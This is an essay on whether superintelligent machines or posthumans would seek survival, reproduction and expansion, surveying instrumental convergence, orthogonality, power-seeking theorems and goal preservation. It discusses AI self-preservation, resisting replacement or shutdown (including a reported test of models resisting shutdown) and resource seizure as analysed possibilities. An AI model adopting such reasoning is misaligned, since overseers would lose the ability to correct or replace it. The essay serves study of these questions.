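# Would a superintelligence want to survive, reproduce and expand? And should humans end their biological limits?

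## Three motives and the beings they are ascribed to

Forecasts of the far future often describe beings that never die, reproduce and settle the galaxy. Some forecasters mean machines far more intelligent than any person. Others mean our own descendants, after technology has freed them from ageing and other limits of the body. Many writers take for granted that either kind of being would want to do these things simply because it could.

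The question covers three motives, and an agent can easily have one without the others. Survival means wanting to continue existing. Reproduction means wanting there to be more agents like oneself, whether copies (duplicates that start with the same goals and knowledge) or successors (new agents, built or born, whose goals may differ from those of the agent they replace). Expansion means wanting more space, matter and energy to use. A hermit may want to live another thirty years and have no children. A parent may die to save a child, and a couple may raise six children in the village where their great-grandparents lived.

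### Machines and posthumans

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in practically every cognitive task. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1966) described much the same thing as an "ultraintelligent machine". He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

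The singularity is a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence improves so fast that it transforms human life beyond prediction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) treated the creation of superhuman intelligence as the essence of the idea, and wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, notes that even sympathetic readers disagree about whether such a sudden break is likely. The definitions of superintelligence and the singularity cover what machines can do and how quickly they improve, but not whether they want anything.

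Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing. Bostrom traces the word to the biologist Julian Huxley, who in 1957 hoped for "man remaining man, but transcending himself". A posthuman is a being descended from humans, by birth, alteration or uploading, with capacities far beyond any present human's. Uploading is the hypothetical transfer of a human mind to a computer. Technicians would scan the brain in fine detail, reconstruct its network of neurons, and run a model of that network on a powerful computer.

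The important difference between these beings for predicting their motives is their starting point. A machine gets its goals from the design or training process that made it, whether or not its engineers intended them. A posthuman begins as a person, or as the child or copy of one, and so has human desires at the start. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, thinks that a digital mind copied from a human brain might keep the original's motives, perhaps even after enhancement had made it superintelligent, though he says the uploading or the enhancement could easily corrupt them.

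Vinge's routes to superhuman intelligence fall on both sides of this division. Computers might "wake up", as might large networks together with their users, and people might become superhuman through intimate links with computers or through biology. He suspected that a being's origins could affect its temperament. Humans carry "millions of years of evolutionary baggage" that makes them see competition as deadly, whereas a creature built from scratch might be more benign. This is a conjecture. Less comfortingly, a creature with no ancestral history of fighting would also have no ancestral history of caring for its young.

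### Ability, reason and motive

An agent values its final goals for their own sake and pursues its instrumental goals because they help it achieve a final goal. Bostrom gives the example of filing a tax return. Hardly anyone values this for its own sake. People file to avoid trouble that would get in the way of things they do care about, such as a comfortable home or time with friends.

The same aim can be final for one agent and instrumental for another. One person wants to live because she values being alive. Her neighbour, who is worn out and in pain, wants to live until his daughter finishes school. Both take their medicine for now, but he will lose this reason to take it once his daughter graduates.

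Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, considered the objection that machines cannot have proper motives because they feel neither pleasure nor pain. He replied that a homing missile behaves as if it had a motive, and that perhaps machines could feel pleasure and pain after all. Forecasting requires only the kind of motive the missile has, which is whatever regularly steers an agent's behaviour towards some outcome, with or without feeling.

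Forecasts of endless life and growth tend to conflate three questions: whether an agent can do something, whether it has a reason to, and whether it is motivated to. A healthy retiree with a boat and good savings can sail round the world. She has a reason to only if the voyage would serve something she cares about. Even with an excellent reason, she may stay at home because she cares more about something else, has never thought of going, or keeps putting it off.

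The same holds for a machine made of software. It may be able to copy itself as easily as a person copies a file. It has a reason to do so if the copies would serve its goals, but not if one instance can do the work or if the copies would use more resources than they bring in. Whether that reason motivates it also depends on whether it notices the reason and whether its decisions follow its reasoning.

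Bostrom observes that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise the instrumental reasons it has, but those reasons depend on its goals and situation as well as its powers. Even a singleton, a single decision-maker able to prevent any rival from challenging its control, might leave a technology undeveloped. It might foresee no use for the technology, judge that developing it would take too many resources, or hold a final value that rules it out. It might also have promised not to develop the technology, or fear that doing so would undermine its own stability. Even nearly complete ability therefore does not settle what an agent will do. Agents with very different final goals may all have reason to pursue some of the same aims, as the thesis of instrumental convergence claims, but supporting that thesis requires an argument about their reasons as well as a list of their powers.

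### Why people want to live and have children

Nearly everyone wants to go on living, and most people want children at some point. This makes humans seem like a counterexample, but these wishes did not come from people using their intelligence to work out what is worth wanting.

Two early humans might differ in temperament. One runs from predators, looks for food before it runs short, seeks a mate and guards the young, while the other is indifferent to all of this. The first will tend to leave more descendants, and if temperament runs in families, those descendants will tend to share it. After many thousands of generations, most people alive are descended from people like the first and have inherited the fears and attachments that made them act this way.

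Fear of injury, hunger, sexual desire and tenderness towards infants spread in this way. A general wish to have as many descendants as possible did not need to spread with them, and few people have one. Natural selection also does not always favour staying alive. An animal's tendency to die for its relatives can spread if the relatives carry the same genes and leave enough offspring. Examples include the worker castes of social insects and mothers that sacrifice themselves for their young, which the roboticist Hans Moravec (1993) cites in *The Age of Robots* as natural precedents for a machine that enjoys serving others.

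Among humans, the wish to live has usually become a final goal, whatever its origin. It is also very old in literature. In the Sumerian epic with which Bostrom begins his history of transhumanism, King Gilgamesh fetches a herb of immortality from the sea bed, but a snake steals it. The wish for children is more complicated. Bostrom remarks that someone may decide to have a child without much liking children, while expecting to love the child for its own sake once it arrives. They may want the experience or the social position of a parent, and the new final goal comes with it. Bostrom attributes much of the appetite for more land and goods than bodily needs require to social concerns about status, mates, friends and influence. An agent with no social life would lack those reasons to acquire more, though it could have others.

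A desire can lead to unexpected behaviour when a being's abilities outgrow the circumstances in which the desire formed. People in rich countries have more food, better medicine and safer births than nearly all of their ancestors, and could raise more surviving children than most of those ancestors did, but they have fewer. Statistics Korea put South Korea's total fertility rate for 2024 at 0.75, meaning that a woman would have an average of 0.75 children over her lifetime at that year's birth rates. Without migration, a population needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself. South Korea is an extreme case, but most rich countries are also below replacement.

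Low fertility shows that more reproduction cannot be inferred directly from greater means. That inference fails for humans, the only intelligent species anyone has been able to observe, even though they began with desires that selection had tied to reproduction. But low fertility does not show that people want children less than they used to, because housing, schooling and careers have made children more expensive for parents, and many people have fewer children than they would like. It is also weak evidence about the very long run, in which selection may favour whoever does reproduce.

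### Picturing machines as people

Bostrom gives a deeper reason why human wishes are a poor guide to machines. He begins his paper by asking the reader to imagine a space of all possible minds, in which human minds form one small, tight cluster. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different because people judge them against other people, but their brains would look nearly identical side by side. There is no reason to presume that a mind outside the cluster fears death or enjoys the company of children.

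People nonetheless attribute human motives to almost anything, as when they say that a car didn't want to start. Bostrom borrows the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of old magazine covers that show a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and treated attractiveness as a property of hers that any onlooker would notice. A giant insect with a different evolutionary history would have no reason to find her attractive. People can make the same mistake about immortality. A long life seems desirable in itself, so they may assume that any mind clever enough to understand the prospect must want it.

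A machine could be stranger than the alien. The alien presumably evolved, so it would not be very surprising if it had motives to do with food, injury, disease, predators and offspring. If it came from a social species, it might also resent free-riders and worry about its reputation. An artificial mind need not care about any of these things for their own sake. Its only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the digits of pi forever.

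A machine need not value its own life, but a given machine still might. Its makers may give it that wish deliberately, or training may produce it by accident. Bostrom was writing in 2012, before engineers trained their most capable systems on enormous quantities of human writing. Such a system can reproduce the way people talk about death and family without sharing the history that gave people their feelings about either. Experiments are needed to find out whether it also acquires anything like their motives. Bostrom's argument leaves that possibility open and rules out only the presumption that a powerful mind will want what people want because it is powerful.

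The writers who did most to spread the idea of undying, ever-growing minds seldom rested it on that presumption alone. Good suggested in 1962 that a machine might not wish to replace itself with a better one, and could instead be allowed to improve itself, for example by becoming larger. But he was supposing a selfish machine, and he gave no argument that a clever one must be selfish. His later paper opens with the survival of man, which he thought depended on building the machine early. Most of the emphasis on growth came from Moravec. In passages collected by organism.earth, he foresaw machines that maintain and reproduce themselves, and in *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992) he declared that as machines grow smarter "space will be theirs". He attributed this to competition, in which programs that earn too little to pay for their memory and computing time shrink and vanish while others grow. An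 article on Moravec excerpted by Elon University describes a "preprogrammed drive to compete", which would mean that the motive comes from the builders. Vinge counted immortality among the most extravagant hopes that humans might have for the singularity, and added that a mind would have to keep growing to live indefinitely without turning into something like a tape loop. In What Is Enlightenment?'s *The technology of universal intelligence* (2003), an interview with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, he expected "our intelligence" to saturate the matter and energy in our area of the universe. When the interviewer asked whether the expansion of human intelligence was an end in itself, Kurzweil supposed that one could say so, which makes it a final goal professed by a human being.

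## Does capability bring motives with it?

Kurzweil was describing his own hopes for the universe. A forecaster who knows nothing about a machine's goals needs a way to infer what it will try to do from what it can do. Bostrom denies that great intelligence brings certain final goals with it, but he thinks it does bring certain instrumental goals, whatever the final goals are.

### Intelligence and final goals

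According to the orthogonality thesis, capability does not bring particular motives with it, and more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The name comes from geometry. If intelligence and final goals were plotted on perpendicular axes, nearly any point on the graph would represent a possible agent. The thesis depends heavily on Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. Intelligence in this sense is like a navigator's skill, which lets her plot a course to any port but doesn't determine which port she chooses.

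Bostrom allows some exceptions in extreme cases. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. An intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

A more serious objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would come to believe that certain things are worth wanting, and that this belief would move it to pursue them. David Hume thought that beliefs never motivate anyone without a desire. If he was right, the objection fails, but Bostrom's argument does not depend on this. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent could have other desires strong enough to override them, or could be extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. He thinks a superb planner might fail to form even moral beliefs, because it could lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral facts fully.

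Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because either way the man could be brilliant at arranging for all his agonies to fall on Tuesdays.

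The thesis is about which agents are possible, not which are likely or how hard it would be to build a machine with a given goal. The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, notes that a system trained for a particular task may be much more likely to want to do that task than to want any of the other things a mind could want. Even so, the thesis undermines the assumption that any clever enough mind must want to live forever, as well as the more comforting assumption that it would give up possessions and devote itself to contemplation.

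### From a useful means to a likely motive

The argument that intelligence brings instrumental goals with it comes mainly from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that advanced AI systems of almost any design would tend to protect themselves, preserve their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources. He called these "drives", by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

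A machine can have a drive of this kind without fearing death. Suppose a machine always takes whichever action it predicts will lead to the most paperclips. It predicts that there will be fewer paperclips if someone destroys it, so it protects itself. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky similarly suggested that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, might decide to turn the Earth into supercomputers to search for a proof more efficiently.

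Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, whereas an instrumental goal is a step in a plan. In his own version, the instrumental convergence thesis, he argues that several instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and so are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources, which can involve expansion. Reproduction is not on the list, so anyone arguing that a machine would make copies or successors has to show that these would help it achieve another goal.

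Bostrom hedges his claims more than many of the people who repeat them. He says that agents that don't value survival for its own sake would still value it "to some degree" as a means to other goals, under "a fairly wide range of conditions". He also says that an agent that can get reliable advice from experts may have little use for becoming more intelligent itself. Some animals even lose brain tissue when they need it less. A sea squirt larva digests part of its brain after it attaches itself permanently to a rock, because it no longer has to find its way around.

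Written out in steps, the argument that an agent will pursue these means goes roughly as follows.

1. The agent has final goals.
2. Certain means, such as continuing to exist and having more resources, would help with most final goals, including this agent's.
3. The agent sees that these means would help.
4. The agent acts on what it sees.
5. Nothing else that the agent values outweighs the help, including whatever it must give up to get the means.
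6. So the agent will pursue these means.

A superintelligence would presumably be good at seeing what helps it. But Bostrom says it need not be fully rational in every domain, so it may not always act on what it sees. The most doubtful inference is from "useful for most goals" to "likely to be pursued", because a means can be useful to nearly everyone and still not be worth the effort.

Gallow illustrates this distinction with money. A billion dollars would help him achieve many of his goals, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire. He values the time it would take more than the wealth, and he would probably fail anyway. An artificial agent can be in the same position. If its only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to invent new technology or gather resources would delay the delivery.

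Some people reply that these drawbacks would be much smaller for a superintelligence, so it would be more willing to accept them. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the drawbacks will be small is assuming something about what the agent wants. This answer is right about an agent that dislikes the means themselves, but less convincing about an agent that cares only about results. If a machine wants to count grains of sand, the only drawback of spending an hour making a better counting tool is that it counts no sand in that hour. A more capable machine could make the tool in a minute. Capability can therefore reduce the drawbacks for some kinds of goal, but a forecaster still has to say which kinds, and by how much.

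### What random goals favour

Several writers have studied how much we can predict about an agent without knowing its final goals. They treat the goals as if drawn at random and ask which choices most of the resulting agents would make.

Suppose an agent must go through one of two doors. Door A leads to a single outcome, and door B lets the agent choose among three others. We draw each outcome's utility, a number for how much the agent values it, independently and at random from between 0 and 1. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the agent's favourite. Three of the four are behind door B, so door B is the better choice with probability 3/4.

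This advantage comes entirely from having more outcomes to choose from. With one outcome behind each door, the probability is 1/2. It is also 1/2 if door B has three outcomes behind it but one is picked at random, because the average of three random numbers is as likely to be below a fourth as above it.

Door B also loses its advantage if choosing it lowers the agent's utility or is risky. If choosing it subtracts c from the agent's utility, door B is better with probability 3/4 − c + c⁴/4, which is almost exactly one half when c is one quarter. If choosing it subtracts nothing but has a probability p of leaving the agent with a utility of 0, door B is the better bet with probability (1 − p) × 3/4, which is one half when p is one third. Extra options are useful to nearly all of these agents, but with a loss or risk of that size, only about half have reason to pursue them.

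The figure of 3/4 also describes an observer's ignorance more than it describes any agent. If engineers have built a machine to want the outcome behind door A, it will go through door A, however many outcomes are behind door B.

Gallow studies a much more general version. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and represents her desires by assigning a random number to every complete way the world might turn out. The numbers are independent, so learning how much she likes one world gives no information about how much she likes another. If Sia faces a single decision with no later choices, she is equally likely to prefer either of any two options. For example, she is as likely to prefer leaving resources alone as gathering them.

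Gallow does find some biases once Sia has several options or will have further choices to make. One bias is towards options that leave less to chance. If an option could lead to many different worlds, its expected utility is an average over them, which tends to be middling. An option that leads to one known world can be very good or very bad for her, so it is more often the best available (and more often the worst). In one illustration with three options, Sia picks them with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 percent. This bias gives her no particular reason to acquire resources or become more intelligent. Making herself more intelligent may even leave more to chance, since she cannot easily foresee what her improved self would choose.

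He also finds that in many decisions Sia is more likely to preserve her desires than to change them, as Bostrom expected. And she is biased towards choices that leave her more choices later, for much the same reason that most of the agents in the example go through door B. If a different prize is available each day for many days and she can take only one, she will probably not take the first, because it is unlikely to be her favourite.

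An agent must survive to make later choices, but a bias towards later choices can still lead it to risk death. In Gallow's example, Sia can take a safe option that certainly keeps her alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Playing opens up more possible futures in which she has choices to make, so a Sia with random desires will probably play.

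He therefore finds no general bias towards self-preservation, self-improvement, better technology or more resources, and calls the convergence thesis mostly false. He adds that one action can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. For example, people asked for a number between one and a billion will say 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone will say either.

Much of this depends on how disorderly Sia's desires are. She might love one world and hate another that differs from it by a grain of sand. Ordinary goals are more orderly. An agent that wants paperclips will like a world with a million paperclips about as much as a world with a million and one, and means that produce paperclips in one situation will often produce them in others. Gallow gives good grounds for doubting that intelligence and ignorance alone yield a wish to survive or accumulate, but weaker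 grounds for doubting that agents would have this wish if their goals had the kind of order that a designer or a training process might give them.

### How much is enough?

An earlier model, in which the agent has more orderly goals, leads to a much more alarming conclusion. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, divide a simple universe into regions. At each step the agent distributes its resources among the regions and acts in each, and these actions may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's total utility is the sum of the scores it gives to the final state of each region. It always finds the best possible plan.

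This agent may exploit a region even if the region's fate makes no difference to its score. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan that repays whatever resources it borrows a "cheap lunch". Solar panels, for example, take energy to build but eventually return more than they took. If the region offers a cheap lunch that does not interfere with the agent's best plan elsewhere, the agent loses nothing by taking it. If the proceeds would let the agent achieve more elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal plan involves exploiting the region. Even an agent that cares a little about the region will exploit it if the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose there.

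They illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region is a row of bits. Each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means used up. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy, and it can use one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. As long as those regions start with enough 0s, it burns every bit, or every bit but one, in the region it does not care about. A plan that left two bits unburned there would not be the best one, because the agent could burn one of them for the energy to create another 1 somewhere else. In a region it does care about, the agent turns what it can into 1s and burns the rest.

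If people live in one of these regions and have their own wishes for it, the agent is unlikely to satisfy them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also reject the suggestion that a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone because there is more energy in space, since it could take both. Anyone who expects it to spare the Earth would have to show that exploiting the Earth uses more resources than it yields, or that the agent cares enough about what happens there. Likewise, the agent would keep trading with humans only while it gained more from trade than from taking their resources.

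The mathematics is sound, but the model assumes several of the things in dispute. The agent wants the highest possible total, it plans perfectly, and the results apply only where the agent can gain more than it gives up. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say the model is unsuited to predicting when a reasoner with limited powers would start to behave this way, and that it deals with powerful rivals only in a limited way. The model is also mainly about resources. The agent stands outside the universe it acts on, so Benson-Tilsen and Soares can represent its death only by adding a rule under which its actions stop having any effect.

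In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Sharadin objects to the claim that resources help with almost any goal. He asks what it means for an action to promote a goal. If it means making success more likely, the action must make success more likely than some alternative would. Doing nothing doesn't always work as that alternative. Suppose a job applicant, Artie, will get the job if he does nothing and lose it if he does anything at all. Doing nothing promotes his goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. Sharadin finds similar problems with other fixed standards of comparison. He concludes that, if promotion is about probability, an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some particular alternative.

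The conclusion that an agent would prefer one option to another is alarming only if the agent is likely to have no other options. Almost whatever a man called Brett wants, eating people would serve him better than eating poison, but this is no reason to avoid him unless those are likely to be his only choices of food.

In the same way, Sharadin accepts that seeking extreme resources would serve almost any goal better than seeking none, but an agent will seldom have only those two options. He rejects the more worrying claim that seeking extreme resources would serve almost any goal better than seeking moderate resources. A stick of gum is as easy to buy with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to be middle-class would fail by getting too rich. Vast resources would help with an open-ended goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, but he argues that trying to get them is harder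 than trying to get a moderate amount, and can fail in more disastrous ways.

Sharadin also considers the view that an action promotes a goal when it makes the world more like one in which the goal is achieved. On this view, counting another grain of sand promotes the goal of counting them all, but buying a warehouse of computers does not. This makes the argument for convergence even weaker. But defenders of the argument have a good reason to reject the view as an account of instrumental reasons, because it seems to imply that shopping for ingredients does not promote the goal of making dinner.

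His examples of easy goals are less decisive than they look. With a million dollars, the person who wants gum could pay the shopkeeper to stay open and send a second buyer in case the first one fails, and each precaution would make success slightly more likely. Bostrom argues that an agent with no better use for its resources could keep adding precautions indefinitely, because even a tiny gain would be worth having. So the disagreement is about how much an agent must give up to gain more resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe an agent that gets back at least as much as it uses, while Sharadin has in mind an agent for whom a fortune is hard to get. Each could be right about a different agent, and a superintelligence might be like Sharadin's when it is new and surrounded by rivals, and like theirs once it has no rivals.

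### When power attracts almost any agent

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) tries to identify when power attracts agents with nearly any goal. He defines power as the ability to affect how likely different outcomes are. Like Gallow, he gives his agents random goals, but he assumes less about those goals, and the utilities of different outcomes need not be independent. He assumes that swapping the utilities of any two outcomes leaves the resulting set of goals equally likely, that no set of goals is ruled out in advance, and that the agent prefers some outcomes to others. He also assumes that the agent always chooses the course of action with the highest expected utility.

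Tarsney proves that a random agent choosing between two positions will more likely than not take the one with more options, provided that position includes every option the other offers. If the better position expands the agent's options in every direction, the agent will take it with probability 1. Extra money or computing power might expand options in this way if it improved the agent's chances at whatever it tried to do.

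Gallow had objected that results of this kind are too easy to obtain. If power means an ability to get what one wants with no downside, then it is useful, but so are birthday candles with no downside. Tarsney replies that his results have consequences for behaviour, because an agent will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to reach a position that expands its options in every direction.

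Survival usually counts as a gain in power on this approach, because an agent that survives can do nothing, just like a destroyed one, but can also do other things. Tarsney therefore thinks that his results partly vindicate the claim that survival is a convergent instrumental goal, whereas Gallow finds no such bias. They disagree because Tarsney treats being dead and being alive but idle as leading to the same outcomes, while Gallow's Sia may care about the difference and may simply prefer a world without herself in it. It is therefore much safer to predict that an agent will try to survive if its goals concern only the world around it than if it may also have wishes about its own existence.

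Tarsney admits something similar about power. If an agent could be strongly enough averse to seeking power, nobody can be certain that it will seek any. He suspects that random agents would still tend to seek power on balance, because when nothing is known about an agent, an aversion to power seems no more likely than a taste for it. He may be right about random agents, but engineers could try to make the aversion more likely.

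He also proves that no ranking of every possible position by power could predict what random agents prefer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a chance of 1/3 each. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three with a chance of 1/6 each. An agent that finds three of the outcomes perfect and the fourth worthless prefers the first position, because it can rule out the worthless outcome there, while its chance of a perfect outcome in the second is at most 5/6. An agent that finds only one outcome worth having prefers the second position, where its chance of getting that outcome is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Neither position is simply more powerful, so to predict which one a random agent would choose, one has to know whether such agents tend to like many of the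 outcomes or only a few.

Most real choices involve trade-offs of this sort. A politician who wins high office gains many options but loses the option of a quiet private life. The exception is an agent that could gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that maximises expected utility can't be in a better position, since it can get whatever it wants most. Nobody is likely to have absolute power in practice, but Tarsney shows that coming close to it would be nearly as attractive. Convergence therefore predicts more about an agent that has a good chance of overpowering everyone else than about one that has to live among equals. Even an agent with a good chance might not try if it already expects to get most of what it wants, or if the attempt would require giving up too much.

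The philosopher David Thorstad has pressed the question of how much power an agent would seek, because an agent may have reason to seek some power without having reason to seek enough to disempower humanity. Tarsney reports that Thorstad (2024) also examined earlier theorems about power-seeking in reinforcement learning, a method that trains systems by rewarding them, and argued that they do not show what their authors claimed. Tarsney's own results leave the question of how much power mostly open. He says it would be most interesting to know how likely an agent is to seek power when its chance of success is small and failure would leave it worse off. One agent's power also does not always reduce another's. For example, if friends are ordering pizza and each will go along with whatever anyone else suggests, each has absolute power over the toppings. They come into conflict when they want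 different things and will not give way.

Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have random or nearly random goals. But he thinks that the exact probabilities in a sense don't matter for anyone worried about catastrophe, since a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

### Must a capable system want anything?

Every version of the argument assumes an agent with final goals. Gallow asks why a superintelligence would need any. Perhaps it could play chess, write emails, manage someone's money and direct air traffic without wanting to do these things or anything else, just as existing machines work without wanting anything, except in a loose sense. He considers this a fair concern but sets it aside.

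In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that superhuman ability could come from a large collection of AI services, each of which does a limited task, such as translating a text or checking the design of a bridge. Together they could outperform human experts at almost everything, including developing better AI, without forming a single agent with overall goals. A translation service may steer very effectively towards a good translation. That is a motive in the thin sense in which Good's homing missile has one, but it gives the service no reason to secure electricity for next year.

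Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who coauthored the model of regions and resources, take the opposite view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that training a system to succeed at long and difficult tasks tends to produce something that behaves as if it wants things, because to succeed the system has to keep pursuing an outcome, notice obstacles and find ways round them. Their argument does not depend on whether the system feels anything.

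Chess programs are evidence for both sides. Benson-Tilsen and Soares observe that a person playing a much stronger program cannot predict its next move but can predict how the game will end. The program protects its queen because losing it usually makes winning harder, though nobody told the program to value queens for their own sake. This is the kind of instrumental goal that the argument implies. But the program does nothing to protect its power supply, even though it cannot win if someone unplugs it, because its goal and plans are confined to the board. Skill at pursuing an outcome can therefore produce instrumental goals within the domain a system plans over without producing any outside it.

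A system that plans over the real world has a much wider scope, and companies have good commercial reasons to build one. Tarsney describes "language agents", in which a user states an objective, a language model makes a plan, and software carries out the plan and revises it as results come in. Because these agents can replace human labour, he expects developers to choose to make AI more agent-like even if they could get intelligence without doing so. Even if Drexler's collection of services is possible, people may build other kinds of systems too.

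Even a language agent gets its first objective from someone, and most objectives come to an end. A system booking a flight has a reason to keep running until it has the ticket, or until the passenger lands if it also has to deal with cancellations. It would have a reason to keep running forever only if it had a goal that it could always serve better by running.

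## What would it mean for a superintelligence to want immortality?

A machine that runs forever is only one kind of immortal machine. When a person's body fails, her thoughts, skills and plans usually end with it, but software can lose one of these and keep the others. Suppose a machine looks after a seed bank in the Arctic. If it wants to last, it could want any of these things to last:

- The running process, which is the computation going on in the machine at this moment. A power cut ends it.
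- The stored program. It survives a power cut, because an engineer can start it again from the disk.
- The goals. They survive even if someone deletes the program, as long as another program cares for the seeds in the same way.
- A line of successors. It lasts as long as each keeper appoints another, even if the later keepers lose interest in seeds and take up orchids.

In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel tests intuitions about the process and the program. Shriya-2, an artificial person started from a March backup, could deny responsibility for a crime the earlier Shriya committed in July. She would clearly have none if she had been started separately in a duplicate body in March, and the only difference is a delay. Schwitzgebel also asks whether Shriya-2 commits suicide if she ends a depressed life so that Shriya-3 can start from a backup made before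 the depression. He asks, too, whether a murder charge should depend on whether the latest backup is ten days or ten years old. Someone who values the process will think a life has ended, while someone who values the program will think Shriya has lost some memories and will care a good deal about the date of the backup.

Parfit thought that people worry too much about whether a copy is the same person. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined a machine that records a traveller's body on Earth, destroys it and builds an exact replica on Mars. He argued that what matters in survival is that someone will have the traveller's memories, intentions and character, and that it matters much less whether the replica is strictly her. If he was right, a good backup gives a person most of what she could sensibly want. But a forecaster doesn't need to settle whether he was right, because a being may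 protect its running process even if that isn't sensible. Whether people care about this continuity could also affect how they become posthuman. The philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes two routes in *Mind Uploading* (2014): replacing parts of the brain gradually, or uploading it from a scan. People who want their process to continue unbroken have a reason to prefer gradual replacement.

### Goals before selves

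Bostrom argues that a software agent may have more reason to preserve its goals than to preserve itself. An agent is more likely to act on its present goals next year if it still has them then, so it has a reason now to prevent anyone from changing them. Humans tend to put survival first, but a program that can move to another computer or duplicate itself loses little when one computer fails. Bostrom imagines software agents that swap memories, download skills and rebuild their own personalities. He suggests that it might then make more sense to count "teleological threads" than bodies or personalities. Each thread is held together by its final values and could last even if every agent in it perished.

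Suppose the managers of the seed bank offer to replace the machine with a better one that has the same goals. If the machine wants only to keep the seeds alive, it should agree, and even help install the replacement. Its main worry should be whether the replacement does have the same goals. Say the machine expects to save 800 of the bank's 1,000 varieties over the next century, while the replacement would save 950 if it shares the goal and none if it doesn't. The machine does better by stepping aside if it is more than about 84% sure that the replacement shares its goal (800 divided by 950). If it is less sure, it has a reason to stay on, or to ask for time to inspect the replacement.

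The answer changes if the goal refers to the machine itself. "The seeds stay alive" doesn't mention who keeps them alive, but "I keep the seeds alive" does. The replacement may have a goal in exactly the same words, but its "I" refers to the replacement. The two machines are then rivals, because each wants to be the one that keeps the seeds alive.

There is a little evidence about how current systems respond to such an offer. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports a test in which three leading models stopped resisting shutdown once researchers told them that a more capable system would replace them, although clearer instructions on how to comply had the same effect.

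Goals stored digitally could last a very long time. Software can compare several copies of a file and correct any that disagree with the majority. If each of three copies independently has a one in a thousand chance of an error at a given place, the majority will be wrong there only about three times in a million. *AGI and lock in* claims more broadly that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, would make it feasible to preserve detailed specifications of values perfectly. Institutions built on such AI could then pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

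An agent able to preserve its goals might still choose to change them, and Bostrom lists several reasons. Potential partners may refuse to deal with an agent they can't trust, so it could adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let them inspect the change. Others may want it to have different goals, and it may want to please or annoy them. It may want to become compassionate. It may also delete part of its goals, such as detailed wishes about seeds from Mars, if that part takes up more storage than it is worth.

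### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, question whether an agent has to preserve its goals to be rational. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* illustrates the difference with a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows that pressing a certain button will do it. His intention to press the button is coherent in a way, but it doesn't follow that he ought to press it.

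The argument for instrumental convergence is meant to cover agents with any final goals, so it relies only on means-rationality. An agent violates means-rationality when it has a goal and fails to take the means to it. But an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it doesn't have to take the means to it. Southan and his coauthors conclude that dropping a goal is never irrational in this sense.

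A critic who replied to Southan online adapted one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will wake up on the second with no wish to finish. She doesn't press it, and on the second day she leaves the wall half painted. That isn't irrational, because by then she no longer wants it blue. The critic argues that she was irrational on the first day, when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted the wall to be blue and keeping that goal was a necessary means to it.

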